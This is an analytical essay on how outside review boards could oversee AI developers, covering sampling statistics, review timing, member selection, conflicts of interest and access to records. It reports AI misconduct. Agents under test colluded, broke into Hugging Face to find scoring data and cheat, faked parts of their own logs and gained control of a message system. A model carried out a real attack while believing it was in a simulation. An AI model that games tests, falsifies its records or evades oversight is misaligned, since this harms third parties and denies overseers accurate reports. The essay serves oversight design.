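Let N be the number of actions, b the number of faulty ones and n the number drawn. The chance of drawing at least one faulty action is

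1 − C(N−b, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. The fraction is the share of possible draws that contain no faulty action. In this case it simplifies to (190 × 189) / (200 × 199), or about 90.2%, which leaves a 9.8% chance of drawing a fault. Reviewers also have to recognise what they have drawn. If they recognise each fault only half the time, the chance of finding one falls to about 4.9%.

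The body would have to draw 59 of the 200 actions to have an even chance of including a fault, and 137 to have a 90% chance. Random sampling works much better for common problems. If 20 of the actions were faulty, ten draws would include at least one of them about 66% of the time. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find sloppy habits but a poor way to find a single disastrous decision.

The body can improve its chances by sorting the actions by risk. Suppose it marks 40 of the 200 as high-risk, perhaps because they involve unreleased models or weakened safeguards. The table shows the chance of picking at least one of the two faulty actions under three ways of allocating the same ten reviews.

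| Where the two faults are | Ten drawn from all 200 | Ten drawn from the 40 high-risk actions | Seven drawn from the high-risk actions and three from the other 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both among the high-risk actions | 9.8% | 44.2% | 32.3% |
| One in each group | 9.8% | 25.0% | 19.0% |
| Both among the other actions | 9.8% | 0% | 3.7% |

Sorting by risk more than quadruples the chance of finding a fault if the body has sorted well, but reduces it to zero if the faults are where nobody thought to look. The contractor platforms were such a place, since Anthropic had not considered them a risk. Three random draws from the lower-risk group would probably have missed them too, but would have had some chance of finding them.

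The formula assumes that every action is equally likely to be picked, so it doesn't apply when the developer chooses the cases. A developer that knows which two actions are faulty can show the body only the other 198, leaving no chance of finding a fault. If the developer doesn't know which actions are faulty, the chance depends on how it chooses, which no formula can supply. The developer can also reduce the chance, though less severely, by padding the list. If it adds 200 genuine but trivial entries, ten random draws have only a 4.9% chance of including a faulty action.

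The numbers in real cases can be much larger. thezvi writes that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during an evaluation, and that three of these led to attacks on real websites. A reviewer who checked 1,000 of these instances at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of the attacks, and would have needed to check roughly 29,000 to have an even chance.

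At this scale, people need software to narrow the search. When Anthropic investigated the missing biological filters, it had its Claude Sonnet 5 model check every message people sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. The Next Web reports that 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and that all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous answers to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse.

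The search was sensible, but it was least thorough on red-teaming conversations, which perhaps needed the most scrutiny. Anthropic says that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of its vendors. In that job, requests for dangerous biology would have looked like ordinary work. If the 30 conversations staff read came from the 378 flagged red-teaming ones, and two of the 378 had concealed real misuse, staff would have had about a 15% chance of reading at least one of the two. An outside body could have asked them to read all 378, which would have taken a few days.

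### How long a fault waits

If actions are spread evenly through the year, a board that meets at fixed intervals reviews each one, on average, half an interval after it happens. That delay is about six weeks for quarterly meetings and six months for annual ones. Actions taken just after a meeting wait about twice as long.

Preparation and writing add to the delay. Under Anthropic's terms, a Risk Report may describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. The reviewers may receive it a week after the board does, and then have 30 days to comment. If the board receives the report at about the time of publication, the reviewers' comments could come, on average, nearly four months after a decision when reports are quarterly, and just over five months after when they come every six months. Anthropic also promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal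 model poses much greater risks than earlier ones, but outside review is compulsory only for the regular Risk Reports.

These delays matter because the models change quickly. The August report describes Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release. It scores about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the company's own capability index, a gap that thezvi equates to about a month of progress. At that rate, models would gain a little over 2 points during the average six-week delay with quarterly meetings, and about 9 points during the average six-month delay with annual meetings. The estimate is rough because the index has wide error bars and thezvi suspects that it understates Model 2's capabilities.

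METR's work shows how a review can become outdated. Its sabotage and research reviews of spring 2026 concerned Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* appeared in May and does not apply to Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that Anthropic was already using in April. The review was still useful as a check on the company's reasoning. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that within three months the company had also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

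More frequent reviews can be less thorough. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. A review body that met every month might likewise receive hastily prepared papers and spend most of its time keeping up with its schedule.

How long a review can wait depends on whether the developer can undo the harm. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained a digital key to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The route had been open for several weeks, but the company cut off access within 90 minutes of learning of it. If a review body had found the problem at its next meeting, the contractors would have had longer to use the models, but Anthropic could still have cut off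 their access just as quickly once it knew.

A review after the fact cannot recover a stolen copy of a model or take back instructions for a weapon. Sabotage by an AI model can also be irreversible if nobody notices it until other systems depend on the corrupted work. Review can only make such harms less likely to happen again. Founders should therefore list the irreversible actions in advance and send them to someone who can refuse permission. The review body can still examine how that person decided.

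### Whether the prospect of review deters

The best reply to these figures is that the prospect of review can change behaviour. A manager who expects outsiders to read a decision later may take more care over it, even if they never read it. Anthropic relies on a similar effect when it publishes safety goals and grades its own progress against them. It calls this a "forcing function" and counts it among the past successes of its policy, though that is the company's own assessment.

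The deterrent effect depends on the chance of discovery and on what happens afterwards. In the illustration with 200 actions, a manager considering one improper action faces a 5% chance that the body will draw it for review. If the members would recognise the fault only half the time, the chance of discovery is 2.5%. A manager who weighed only the expected gain and loss would be deterred only if the penalty for exposure were at least 40 times the gain. Few review bodies can impose penalties that large. Most people don't calculate like this, and a scientist may dread a critical paragraph in a public report far more than the odds justify. The body can also raise the chance of discovery for the riskiest work by choosing its own cases and keeping its choice secret until the developer can no longer tidy the files.

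The prospect of review deters only people who know they are doing something questionable. Nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic chose to leave the biological filters off for eleven months, and fear of a review would not have reminded staff of a setting they had forgotten. Deterrence also cannot be relied on to restrain the AI models. In one of the attacks described in the letter to Anthropic, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. The prospect of review could have influenced only the people who built the test, who might then have checked its internet connection before starting it.

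## Choosing and paying the members

A good sample of cases is useful only if its reviewers can recognise faults and are willing to report them. Many people who know enough about advanced AI to recognise faults have ties to a developer that make outsiders doubt they would report them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that organisations specialising in outside safety tests of the most advanced models probably had only a few hundred full-time staff doing that work. METR had between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Many experts hold shares in developers, and the paper warns that excluding all of them could leave too few people to do the job.

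Owning shares is the most visible tie to a developer, but not the only one. An assessor who owns none still needs the developer's permission to examine its next model, and she could be refused if she writes a harsh report. Other assessors depend on foundations that also support developers. Few people have both the testing experience and the financial independence that Anthropic requires of its reviewers.

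Appointment rules can't create more experts, but they can limit how far the developer is able to reward or punish the ones who serve.

### Nomination and appointment

The developer is the obvious choice to nominate members, because it knows what skills the work needs and has to trust the members with its secrets. But it also gains most from a lenient board. Open applications, or nominations from universities and professional bodies, help prevent the developer from filling the board with friends. These methods take longer, though, and nominators who know little about AI may prefer famous people to people who can read a test log. One compromise is for outsiders to draw up the shortlist and for the developer to object to individuals in writing, on security grounds only.

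Who nominates members matters less if someone else appoints them, or at least has to approve the choice, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does. A separate appointing group protects against a developer that would pass over likely critics. But it also creates a second selection problem, because the group is only as independent as the people who chose it.

The protests that ended Google's external council in 2019, before its first meeting, were mainly about one appointment. In late March the company had named eight people to its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times that year. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition for her removal because of her statements on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, announced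 that he would not serve. Google closed the council on 4 April.

The petitioners thought appointing James endorsed her views. The argument for including her was that a council on the social effects of AI needed conservatives too. Such a dispute is hard to settle when a council's job is to advise on values, but it should matter less in after-the-fact review, where members establish what happened and compare it with what the developer promised.

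Google had made every appointment itself, so it had to defend the choice, reverse it or dissolve the council. A separate appointing group with published criteria could have answered the petition instead. A shortlist open to comment would have drawn the objections before the launch, though it would also have given campaigners a chance to block anyone controversial.

### Terms and removal

A member who wants a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it. A single fixed term removes that reason, but the board then loses people just when they know the company well. Five years is probably about right for a board that meets quarterly, although a member's technical knowledge may be out of date by the end.

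Staggered terms add some protection. If five members serve five-year terms and one seat opens each year, a developer that gained control of appointments would need three years to choose a majority.

Members also need protection against dismissal after a critical report. Usually, they can be removed only for listed causes, such as a breach of confidentiality, a concealed conflict of interest or repeated absence, and the appointing group makes the decision. This makes it harder to remove someone who is merely idle or wrong. The developer can also evade the rule by reorganising. DeepMind, for example, closed its whole panel without dismissing any individual member. The rule should therefore treat closing the body, or leaving its seats empty, as a removal that needs the same approval.

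### Size and skills

A small board is cheap, easy to convene and less likely to leak, but it can have too few members left when some step aside because of conflicts of interest. If each member has a 30% chance of a conflict in any given case and the board needs three members without one, a board of five would fall short in about 16% of cases and a board of seven in about 3%. These figures assume that conflicts are unrelated, but real ones cluster, for instance when one foundation supports several members. Seven members also cost more, and each may prepare less carefully, expecting that someone else has read the file.

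A board of five or even seven people can't cover every subject. The essential skills are testing AI models, computer security, the law that applies to the developer, and investigation. Investigation is easy to overlook, but an accident investigator or experienced auditor, who may know little about AI, can tell when someone is avoiding a question.

Members can hire specialists for expertise the board lacks, such as a biologist for a review of weapons risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the same arrangement for audit teams, provided a lead auditor takes responsibility for the whole audit. Someone on the board still has to know enough about each main risk to ask specialists the right questions, as the DeepMind panel's narrow legal advice showed.

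### Pay and the budget

Unpaid members can say their opinions weren't bought, but the DeepMind panel found unpaid work unsustainable. A fee widens the choice of members and lets the board expect more work from them, but it also gives them income they could lose.

Suppose a member earns $20,000 a year from the board by working 20 days at $1,000 a day. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to an audit firm's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. If the same limits applied to a member's total income, she would have to earn more than $180,000 a year elsewhere to stay under 10%, or about $113,000 to stay under 15%. Many academics and charity workers earn less, so a strict limit would favour the well paid, some of whose salaries come from the AI industry.

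Members should receive a flat cash fee, fixed before their term begins. Payment in shares would give them a stake in the company's success.

Whoever controls the budget can also limit an investigation. If the developer pays each invoice, it learns which experts the members want to hire and can question any choice that worries it. A yearly sum that members spend as they choose, like the DeepMind panel's £50,000, prevents this for a year at a time. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* describes a similar rule at a non-profit that technology companies helped to found, which receives its main corporate funding as general support rather than for specific programmes, to limit the companies' influence over its agenda. A company that dislikes the work can still give less the next year.

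Paying in advance gives the board more security. A developer whose board costs $500,000 a year could place $1 million in a trust and top it up annually. If the developer stopped paying, the members would have two years' money to finish their work and publish it. However, the developer would have to set up a separate legal entity with its own accounts, and it couldn't get its money back if it found the board useless. The trust also wouldn't protect the board's access to documents, which the developer could withdraw the day it stopped paying.

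### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that the way reviewers are chosen and paid affects their findings comes from pollution control in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment in the state of Gujarat.

Since 1996 the state's more polluting plants had needed a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant chose and paid. The firm sent its readings to the regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Despite these rules, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile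 plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

The sample was all 473 plants eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Random assignment put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the result.
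- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool that the researchers had raised. The fee covered the average cost of an audit and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

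Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. The auditors had reported airborne particles within the legal limit at 93% of these plants, but the colleges' back-checks found 59% above it. The auditors had placed 73% of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, while the back-checks found only 19% there. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

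The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants assigned to them by lot than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore can't be due to more honest firms joining the scheme. This suggests that a review body needs good terms of appointment even if its founders look for members with integrity.

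A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution fell, but the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The result depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

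The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the plants that reduced their pollution were the worst polluters and had started far above the limit. These plants were also the most likely to be punished if reports were honest. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

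Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. They also note that two years may be too short for auditors and back-checkers to start colluding. Under both systems, around three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, and the researchers suspect that under the old system the dirtiest plants were among them. Choosing auditors differently doesn't help with plants that avoid the audit, and a review board would have the same problem with projects missing from the developer's list, however its members were chosen.

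The regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012 but didn't introduce them until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes and supported this one. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, also credits the experiment with the reform.

### What one developer's board can copy

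In Gujarat, a regulator oversaw hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, whereas a single developer's board reviews one company and usually has no authority backing it.

| Feature in Gujarat | What the board can copy | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors drawn at random | Outsiders vet a pool of candidates, then draw members by lot | The pool is small, and everyone in it would review the same company |
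| Payment from a central pool | A trust holds money that the developer has paid in advance | A second source of money |
| A flat fee that covers the work | All of it | Nothing, if the fee reflects the hours needed |
| Back-checks | Other reviewers repeat a random sample of finished reviews | An instrument that can measure whether a judgement was right |
| A bonus for accuracy | Nothing | A known right answer to reward |
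| A regulator that punishes the worst cases | Nothing | Power to impose a penalty |

Back-checks are the most useful feature to copy after the flat fee. A second reviewer can check whether the first one opened the logs, copied the figures correctly and interviewed the right people. The two can disagree on judgement without either being wrong, but a board whose findings are always milder than the second reviewer's should explain why. Back-checks also expose the developer's secrets to more outsiders. A bonus for agreeing with the second reviewer would be a mistake, because members would start guessing what that person was likely to think.

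Generous pay could even do harm if the developer can remove members. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors under the new system may have reported more honestly because good fees gave them more to lose if the regulator struck them off for lying. But a well-paid member whom the developer can dismiss has more to lose by being candid. Founders should therefore decide who can dismiss members before deciding how much to pay them.

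Several developers could come closer to the Gujarat model by paying into a shared fund, which an outside body would use to pay the reviewers it assigns to each company. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists an industry levy among the alternatives to payment by the company under audit, along with payment by insurers, regulators or business customers. It recommends none of them yet, because so few have had a real test, but it calls for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026, before the present arrangement becomes hard to change.

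### Rules on conflicts of interest

As long as developers pay their reviewers, the reviewers need rules for their existing ties to developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes rules for professional auditors, most of which also suit a review body. Many of its authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they would have to follow the rules but would also gain from a larger market for audits.

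The paper's rule is that the person leading an audit should own no shares in the company directly and should disclose indirect holdings, such as shares held through a fund. Other team members may hold shares if they disclose them, a concession to the shortage of experts. The paper also notes that many developers are private companies, so former employees can't always sell their shares at short notice.

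People who move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, should observe a cooling-off period. The paper does not specify its length. If a long wait would exclude too many people, the paper suggests letting a recent employee work on one narrow technical question under someone else's lead. The risk is that the lead auditor leads in name only while the recent employee does the real work. The paper therefore suggests that lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement it says has improved results in financial auditing.

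An audit firm should also avoid depending heavily on one client. According to the paper, the usual 10% or 15% limits probably would not work in a field with so few developers, and the limit may have to be higher. A single developer's review body gets all its money from one company, so the limit can apply only to the members' personal incomes.

The remaining safeguard is disclosure, preferably in a public register. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside assessors, has a standard that requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, in their evaluations. Transluce's *Governance* dates the standard to December 2025. The timing of disclosure also matters. *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reports that Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, did not reveal until late December 2024 that OpenAI had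 supported the creation of FrontierMath, its test of advanced mathematics. The delay drew accusations of impropriety that disclosure at the start might have avoided.

Apollo Research has published part of its policy in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It generally asks developers to pay a fair market rate and refuses any fee that depends on the result. It accepts no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a developer must step aside from evaluating that developer. This rule is stricter than the one in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which allows junior members of a team to keep their shares. But the published part mentions no cooling-off period, no limit on one client's share of Apollo's income and no register of staff interests.

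METR takes no money from AI companies, is funded mainly by donations and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. However, the companies it assesses give it a significant amount of free model access, which it uses partly for its own research and engineering. Access beyond what testing requires is a benefit that a company could withdraw. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* also presents philanthropic funding as a guarantee of independence. Donations remove the developer's control over pay but leave an evaluator dependent on its donors, who may have their own interests in AI.

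METR's model is cleaner if donors are willing to pay, but they may not want to subsidise a wealthy company's review board. A board funded by the developer can still adopt Apollo's rules and add the ones Apollo lacks.

### A board of five

Suppose an appointing group has chosen five people for a developer's review body, at the $20,000 fee used above. The first is a machine-learning researcher who owns $400,000 of the developer's shares. The second is a biologist whose laboratory gets 40% of its budget from a foundation that also funds some of the developer's biosecurity research. The third, a security engineer, left the developer 14 months ago and has sold her shares. The other two, an accident investigator and a lawyer, have no ties to the company. The rules set a one-year cooling-off period and require three members for any finding.

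| Member | May she or he sit? | When to step aside | What the public register shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researcher | Only after selling the shares | No standing reason after the sale | The former holding and the date of sale |
| Biologist | Yes | Reviews of work that the foundation pays for | The foundation, the size of the grant and its renewal date |
| Security engineer | Yes | Reviews of work that her old team began or approved while she was there | Her former job, her leaving date and any continuing benefits |
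| Accident investigator | Yes | If a new tie arises | A statement of no known ties |
| Lawyer | Yes | If a new tie arises | A statement of no known ties, including through other clients |

*Frontier AI Auditing* might let the researcher keep the shares, since its ban covers only lead auditors. But every member of a five-person board helps decide the findings, so the ban should apply to all of them. If a critical report lowered the share price by 5%, the researcher would lose $20,000, as much as a year's fee. The same fall would cost someone with $300,000 in an index fund only $300 if the fund held 2% of its money in the developer, so disclosure would be enough. If the researcher can't sell, the board can still hire him to answer a narrow technical question that doesn't affect the company's value.

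Whether the biologist should sit on the board depends on what the foundation that pays for 40% of her laboratory gains from the developer's success. The foundation owns no shares in the developer, so a critical report wouldn't make it poorer. If it owned a large stake, she should not sit on the board while it funds that much of her laboratory.

The engineer has completed her cooling-off period, but the developer must release her from any promise not to criticise it. She should also agree not to work for it for a year after her term, so that she isn't reviewing a future employer.

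Suppose the board examines a biological-weapons test that the engineer's old team designed and the foundation paid for. The engineer and the biologist both step aside, and so does the researcher if he hasn't sold his shares. That leaves only the investigator and the lawyer, one short of the required three, and neither can judge the biology.

The appointing group should therefore name two reserves at the start, including a biologist with no link to the foundation. The members who step aside can still explain in a recorded session how the test worked, and leave before the others discuss it.

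Members without a conflict of interest should decide who steps aside. If too few of them are left, the group that appoints the board should decide. The developer may report a conflict but shouldn't rule on it, since it could then remove a critic by donating to her university. The board should disclose such a donation, but the critic should step aside only if she sought the money or stands to benefit from it.

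## Getting the information

Even well-chosen board members can reach the wrong conclusion if the developer shows them only part of the record. They usually can't tell how much is missing, so the terms of access should give them both the material and a way to check that it is complete.

### Levels of access

A board can have different levels of access, from a published report to logs that outsiders hold. At each level, it can find misconduct that it would miss at the level before.

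| What reviewers can use | Misconduct it could reveal | Misconduct it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public report | A claim of safety that the published evidence does not support | A bad test result behind a redaction |
| The unredacted report | A redaction that hides an embarrassment and protects no secret | An incident that the authors left out |
| Documents on request | A test result that the authors misreported | A warning in a memo that no outsider knows about |
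| Interviews with staff the developer picks | A test that engineers ran carelessly | Pressure on an employee whom the developer did not pick |
| Interviews with anyone | A manager who overruled a safety engineer | A cover-up by two people who both keep quiet |
| Free search of internal records | Messages in which those two people planned the cover-up | Messages that they deleted before the search |
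| Logs that outsiders hold | The deletion of those messages | A plan made in person, or work on a system that sends nothing to the logs |

Reports, redacted or not, mainly let reviewers test the developer's argument. When Anthropic gave METR its unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also assessed how much the redactions covered and whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. METR (2026) reviewed a version dated 11 February and a revised one received on 3 March, and promised an updated review if the final public version differed in ways that affected its opinion. Without such a promise, a developer could publish a different text from the one its reviewers had endorsed.

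Documents and interviews let reviewers compare the argument with other evidence. For its pilot review of Anthropic, METR (2025) received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Staff may have written the documents before anyone expected a review, which makes them hard to tailor to it, but they may not address the reviewer's question. Written answers address the question, but lawyers may have polished the wording. In an interview the reviewer can follow up on a vague reply, but people forget things and protect their colleagues.

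If the developer picks the interviewees, it will probably send the people who know the work best, who are often also responsible for it.

A board that can search a developer's internal records freely doesn't need to know what to ask for. This is also the most intrusive kind of access, since the records contain customer data, legal advice and private conversations. A developer has good reasons to exclude some of these, but any exclusion could be used to hide information from the board. For example, managers could copy a lawyer into an awkward discussion and then claim that it is legally privileged.

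Access to a model doesn't give a reviewer access to the company. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 over an online connection and could read its raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. This helped METR measure what the model could do, but didn't show whether managers had followed their own safety rules. Apollo Research argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

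### The review of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks began exchanging messages, although the company had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test was scored, so that they could cheat.

OpenAI let outsiders investigate while its own inquiry was still under way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the team as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, a METR contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate.

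OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July. It invited the team back twice in August, after the team questioned how OpenAI had put the data together and noted that the data were incomplete. On the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts of individual agents' work, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third, OpenAI added a set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for every agent that had used the main message board. Until then, the team had thought that a name in the messages referred to a project phase, but it belonged to one of the agents.

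The team received about 1,300 transcripts, including raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request more data but could not search the company's systems themselves. They could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

OpenAI set the period that METR's investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in by agents into OpenAI's own systems, the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. These exclusions matter a great deal to a body judging the developer. METR's chronology records that heavy agent activity caused an outage on 4 July, and that OpenAI began a security investigation the next day and approved a restart of experiments on 7 July.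 The attack followed within days. METR was investigating the agents' behaviour, so it did not assess whether the decision to restart was reasonable.

Three people could not read the transcripts in six days because many ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively.

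GPT-5.6 Sol also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR wrote that it saw no specific case of its AI analysts lying but could not rule it out, and that it could not have done a similar investigation in the time without them. A review body could avoid this conflict by using another company's model, but that would send the developer's secrets to a competitor. An open model on the reviewers' own machines would be safer if it were capable enough.

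OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed METR to publish thirty of them. METR paraphrased some of the others. It stated at the top of the public version that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where noted.

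METR also disclosed that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They still stand by their main conclusions.

### Testing whether the records are complete

Of METR's techniques, the check for missing transcripts is the most useful to other reviewers. METR randomly sampled 100 of the agents' messages and searched its transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this, it concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board.

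A sample of 100 messages can support such a claim. If agents missing from the dataset had written 5% of the messages, the chance of drawing none of theirs would be only about 0.6%.

This check could not reveal missing messages, because METR drew its sample from the messages it already had. To find missing ones, it worked in the other direction, searching the transcripts for signs that agents had communicated elsewhere. It found some, but judged that such messages were a small minority. Financial auditors also check in both directions. They trace delivery notes to the accounts to find unrecorded sales, and trace accounting entries back to delivery notes to find sales that never happened.

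Even a full set of files can contain incomplete or false records. Most of METR's transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and in about 7% of them the agent had faked part of its own record. The fakes METR found were small tests and easy to spot. OpenAI attested that it had removed nothing from the transcripts, and METR saw no sign that it had. But by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the messages, agents had gained enough control of the system holding them that they could feasibly have changed them. METR thinks significant changes are unlikely but cannot rule them out.

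A review body can run similar checks on a developer's human staff, such as comparing two lists of incidents from separate sources to estimate how many incidents are on neither. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. Suppose the developer's log contains 40 incidents, and interviews with staff reveal 20, of which 15 are also in the log. The log then seems to hold three quarters of all incidents, so the total would be about 53 (40 ÷ 0.75). The two lists together cover 45, which leaves about eight unreported. The true number is probably higher, because serious incidents are more likely to be both logged and remembered.

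Reviewers can also ask a named officer to certify in writing that the records are complete. Certification doesn't guarantee that they are, but the officer will have to explain the statement if a missing file turns up later.

### What a central log would add

Reviewers with access to Anthropic's planned central log could draw entries at random and check whether the company's reports account for them, much as METR traced messages to transcripts. They would also depend less on staff remembering where the evidence was.

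The log would still be incomplete. For example, it would have received nothing from Anthropic's contractor platforms while their logging was off. Someone would have had to notice the missing entries, perhaps by comparing the list of systems that send entries with the list of systems the company pays to run. The software that monitors such records can have weaknesses too. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

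A more basic problem is that Anthropic would hold the log, so a person or an AI agent with enough control of it could change an entry before a reviewer read it. The review body could detect such changes by keeping hashes of the log, which would not require it to hold the developer's secrets. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. The developer would send the review body a hash of the new entries every hour. If the members later read the entries, they could recalculate the hash and check whether it matched.

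Hourly hashes would leave less than an hour to falsify an entry undetected. They take little computing power and reveal nothing useful about the contents. However, they can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it, or that staff recorded everything they should have.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms for embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators come closer to free search than any periodic board has. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit them. Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's team had started, and said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems about as well as the company does. OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (which studies the behaviour of AI systems) and Goodfire (which analyses the internal workings of models).

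NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. The table compares them with OpenAI's four agreements.

| Arrangement | Team, task and access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, tier one (SecureBio) | A narrow task, such as one chapter of a Risk Report | Only with Anthropic's approval |
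| Anthropic, tier two | More information than tier one | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and evaluators can object in public |
| Anthropic, tier three (METR) | Six people, with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Similar to tier two |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months, to test whether models could secretly work against their developer | Two public reports, with redaction of confidential information |
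| OpenAI and METR | A search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks on site, to assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Public findings, but none about models used only inside the company |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Analysis of models' inner workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

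Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at a task.

METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing what they cover. Before these terms were settled, Reuters reported that both companies wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

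OpenAI tailors access to each task. According to its announcement, quoted by ITPro, assessors may receive resources including source code, training data, monitoring systems, unfinished versions of models and conversations with staff. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its six-week project with OpenAI as an initial exercise. The two organisations hope to follow it in early 2027 with about eight weeks of broader work, including a study of how test results affect decisions to release a model.

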